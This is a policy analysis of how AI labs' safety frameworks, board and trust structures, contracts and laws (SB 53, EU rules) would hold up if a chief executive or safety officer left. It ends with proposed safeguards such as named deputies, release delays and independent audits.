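All five labs have published safety frameworks, and each can rewrite its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can change only if both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose the change. The board then decides after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses most of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version with a list of what changed, but it can wait until the day the new version takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

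Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous abilities, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. Senior managers can propose changes to it, and OpenAI's lawyers run the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight," which may mean less than approval. OpenAI then has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. If the company loosened a rule a week before launching a model, the public might not find out until 23 days after the launch.

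OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise calls its policy voluntary and covers legal requirements in separate documents. A new leader at either company could therefore weaken the more ambitious document without changing the one the law requires.

OpenAI's legal document also shows how quickly a procedure can go out of date. It lists the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness among those who can propose changes. By August 2026, safety systems had an interim head, and OpenAI was disputing a report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team.

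### Boards, trusts and founders' votes

Governance rules determine who can hire and fire the chief executive. A rule that protects a careful leader from impatient investors can also prevent anyone from removing a careless one.

| Lab | Who chooses the directors | Who could keep a chief executive in office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The foundation's directors |
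| Anthropic, after its planned share sale | The trust chooses a majority, and the co-founders control most votes for the rest | The directors, though the trust can replace most of them |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with most votes held by Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who is senior to DeepMind's head |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Zuckerberg himself |
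| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls its parent company, SpaceX | Musk himself |

The foundation's directors can still remove Altman, as their predecessors did in 2023. They also have a Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, which OpenAI (2025) describes as overseeing major model releases. The accord calls for similar committees at Meta and xAI, but Zuckerberg or Musk could use his votes to replace directors who defied him.

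Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A single special share will give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), that share lapses after the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. The founders' control would therefore survive the loss of any four of them, including the chief executive.

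According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by outside investors to take over the board. The trust would also gain influence once the founders left. Until then, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule it. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Even if the trust outlasts the founders, it may not share their view of which risks matter most.

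The trust's power is also indirect. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It could replace the directors who approved a dangerous release, but it couldn't stop the release.

Empty seats can undermine even a well-designed rule. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counted seven seats on Anthropic's board in early October, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, so the trust's choices held three of the six occupied seats instead of the majority it had a right to, and the chief executive could break a tie. The post also notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how shareholders could dissolve it.

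### Contracts

Someone outside the company can enforce a contract. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it accepted conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which included keeping the Safety and Security Committee with the nonprofit and preserving its power to halt a release. A new chief executive could not cancel those terms alone. But the terms still depend on the two attorneys general being willing to enforce them, and those officials are also replaced over time.

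Agreements with outside evaluators could work the same way. If Anthropic's agreement lets either side leave at a month's notice and keeps the terms secret, a successor could end it and the public might never know. If the successor has to give public notice with reasons, the evaluators can reply.

### What the law fixes in place

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect certain staff who warn of catastrophic danger. A new leader therefore can't quietly ignore the published rules. But the company still decides most of what its framework contains, so a new leader can weaken the rules as long as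 the company explains why.

EU law has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which, as CIO Dive notes, calls for technical documentation that EU officials can review. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the law still covers it.

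The European rules come closer to dealing with a change of leader. METR's (2025) template for companies following the Code has sections on assigning responsibility for each risk, giving the people responsible enough resources, and promoting a healthy risk culture. OpenAI has assigned its Irish subsidiary's board to oversee these risks for EU purposes. That board would remain if Altman left, though it may have little practical power over its parent company.

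California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while EU fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that pace, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of sales, and the EU's maximum would be roughly $2 billion. Laws can also change, and Congress could override California's.

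### A removal one week before a release

Suppose Anthropic has ended its pause and will release its most capable model yet in seven days. The board removes the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer resigns in protest. The July 2026 version of the policy, still current in December, would apply as follows.

The company's own specialists run the tests, assess the risks and draft the analysis. The policy does not tie this work to any named person, so the work can continue after a leader leaves unless the specialists leave too.

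Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether release plans can go ahead. Both jobs are now empty. The policy requires the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer, but it names no deputy, sets no deadline for filling a vacancy and does not specify who makes the appointment. The board would presumably choose an interim chief executive, who could pick a new safety officer the same day. Nothing in the policy prevents one person from holding both jobs and making these decisions alone.

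The board can overrule the two officers because it supervises the interim chief executive. Anthropic's policy normally requires the company to inform the board and the trust only after the officers have approved a Risk Report, the broad assessment it publishes every three to six months. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, highlights this requirement as an additional safeguard. But the people who draft the report have much influence over which argument it relies on.

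The trust can also ask for an outside review. Even without a request, Anthropic must commission one if the public version of the report leaves out important information and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. In the example, people who had just taken over would have to decide whether the new model crosses that threshold, which could be a close call. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day earlier Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met it.

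Even a mandatory review might come too late, because the policy gives reviewers 30 days to comment and does not require the lab to delay the release until they do. The model could have been in use for more than three weeks by the time the public read their conclusions.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. California's law separately requires a report at release. If Anthropic's shares were trading when its chief executive left, it would have four business days to disclose the exit. The policy does not require it to announce the safety officer's resignation or the reason for it.

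An employee who thought the release broke the rules could report it anonymously to an executive outside the safety officer's department. Anthropic would have to investigate promptly and tell the board if it confirmed a serious safety risk. Otherwise, the board might hear of the complaint only in its next quarterly update. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report in full, so quite a few people could notice a problem, but it is much less certain that any would speak up in the week after a dismissal.

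If one safety executive resigned from OpenAI, the rest of the Safety Advisory Group would remain, which makes its recommendations more resilient. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on the group's advice, so an interim chief executive could reject it. The Safety and Security Committee could then intervene. The accord's board committee would have a similar role at Google, Meta and xAI, if those companies set it up as agreed.

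### Commitments that changed while the leader stayed

Labs have often weakened or missed commitments without any change at the top.

| Lab and date | Earlier commitment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Google removed the pledge |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk | OpenAI dropped the limit and allowed for weaker safeguards if rivals had taken similar risks |
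| xAI, May 2025 | To finish its safety framework within three months of a February draft | xAI published it in August |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | To keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did | Anthropic moved its most ambitious safety standards into recommendations for the whole industry |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | To show full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance | Anthropic must now show them to at least 200 employees |

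Pichai, Altman, Musk and Amodei were in charge throughout, so these cases show that a lab can lose a commitment even when its leader stays, though dismissals may still do harm.

OpenAI's change was less drastic than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A model with dangerous abilities could pass under either version if its safeguards were strong enough. The allowance for rivals did loosen the rules, however. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. Experts were divided, and some praised the company for publishing its new rules at all.

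Anthropic's rewrite matters more because its policy had been unusually strict. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required that, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The 2026 version lists measures every developer should take, but states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

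This is a reasonable argument about the world as a whole, but it makes the commitment weakest when competition is fiercest, which is when a leader will most want to ignore it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet happened.

Nine months later, Amodei paused general releases although competitors had made no matching promise in the accord. The company's conduct became stricter in this respect even though its written policy had become looser. Both changes happened under the same chief executive, and a successor would find the stricter conduct easier to abandon than the written policy.

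Not every amendment weakened Anthropic's policy. One in April 2026 gave the trust the right to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months. With so many changes, readers need a record to spot the important ones. Anthropic keeps a change log, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the old wording of safety goals that the company has met or changed. One goal was to build an automated system that finds weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as outside hackers do. Anthropic reported meeting this goal in October, nearly three months early.

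### Rules that are too hard to change

A rule that nobody can change will preserve mistakes along with good practice. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, partly because its staff were improving the tests, and replaced some of the specified tests with ones it considered better. The policy also called for a safety margin that the company did not know how to measure reliably (Anthropic, 2026). If amendments had needed a year of negotiation, Anthropic would have had to choose between running worse tests and breaking its own rules. Boeing's procedure for removing parts shows how long a flawed rule can last, since it stayed confusing for ten years.

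Companies also have an interest in describing any loosening of a commitment as a technical improvement. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, about a week before first applying it. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger for models at that level of capability. The argument may be correct, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before the company applied it.

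One compromise would be to make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen it. A lab could adopt stricter rules at once, but publish looser ones 60 days before they took effect, with the board's reasons. A new chief executive then couldn't loosen the framework to fit a launch planned for the following week. But many changes make a framework stricter in some ways and looser in others. Replacing a fixed list of tests with a general duty to make a convincing case, as Anthropic did in 2024, could be an improvement under an honest leader but give a dishonest one a loophole. The trust or an outside reviewer could decide whether the 60-day delay applied to such changes.

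Rules that protect leaders are riskier than rules that protect procedures. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's founders could give away 98% of their shares and still control the special share's votes. This control shields them from investors who want faster releases. If the founders' judgment became the problem, the trust would be the main check on them. Meta and xAI have no comparable check, because each company's founder both runs it and controls the votes. These arrangements are becoming more common among the companies that labs compete with for money and staff. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares.

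### Safeguards that labs could adopt

The easiest improvement would be to name deputies for the people who sign. Anthropic's policy could specify that a deputy takes over the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties as soon as the post is vacant, and that nobody can sign in two roles. Companies with succession plans rely less on interim chief executives, and the same preparation should help with safety jobs. The deputy should come from a different team than the officer, so that the two are less likely to leave together.

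A second signature helps only if the second signer judges independently. Suppose each signer has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in a model.

| Who signs | Chance that the flawed model passes |
|---|---|
| One person | 20% |
| Two people who judge independently | 4% |
| Two people, the second of whom copies the first half the time | 12% |
| One person who holds both jobs | 20% |

An interim safety officer just appointed by the interim chief executive may be closer to the third row than the second. Extra signatures also cause delays. If each signer wrongly blocks one safe model in ten, two independent signers will together block 19% of safe models.

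A lab could also postpone any major release for, say, two weeks after either post falls vacant. This would give the new people time to read the evidence and staff time to raise concerns. The delay would cost the company some sales, and directors might put off removing a bad leader because a launch was close. They could reduce that problem by allowing an earlier release if the trust or the board's safety committee approved it in writing.

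Protected reporting is harder to get right. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against people who report breaches, and sends a copy of any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a director. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, who has more power to retaliate. Since the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026, staff at other labs may also want to know exactly what they can tell an outside evaluator. A written list of permitted topics would protect them better than a general promise and help the company act against real leaks.

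Outside audits vary in what they check. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, which would reveal a missing signature but not a poor decision. Its outside reviews of Risk Reports examine the reasoning, and the reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in the company. The accord calls for auditors to assess whether a lab's controls work, which is closer to what the public needs to know.

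An audit protects against a new leader only if that leader can't cancel it, as was true of the oversight at Millstone. A new leader can cancel a voluntary audit unless a contract or law prevents it. Without waiting for legislation, a lab could pay for several years of audits in advance and give its trust or foundation the sole power to dismiss the auditor.

Most of these safeguards depend on outsiders knowing when something has changed. Labs could publish who holds each safety post named in their frameworks and update the list within four business days of any change.
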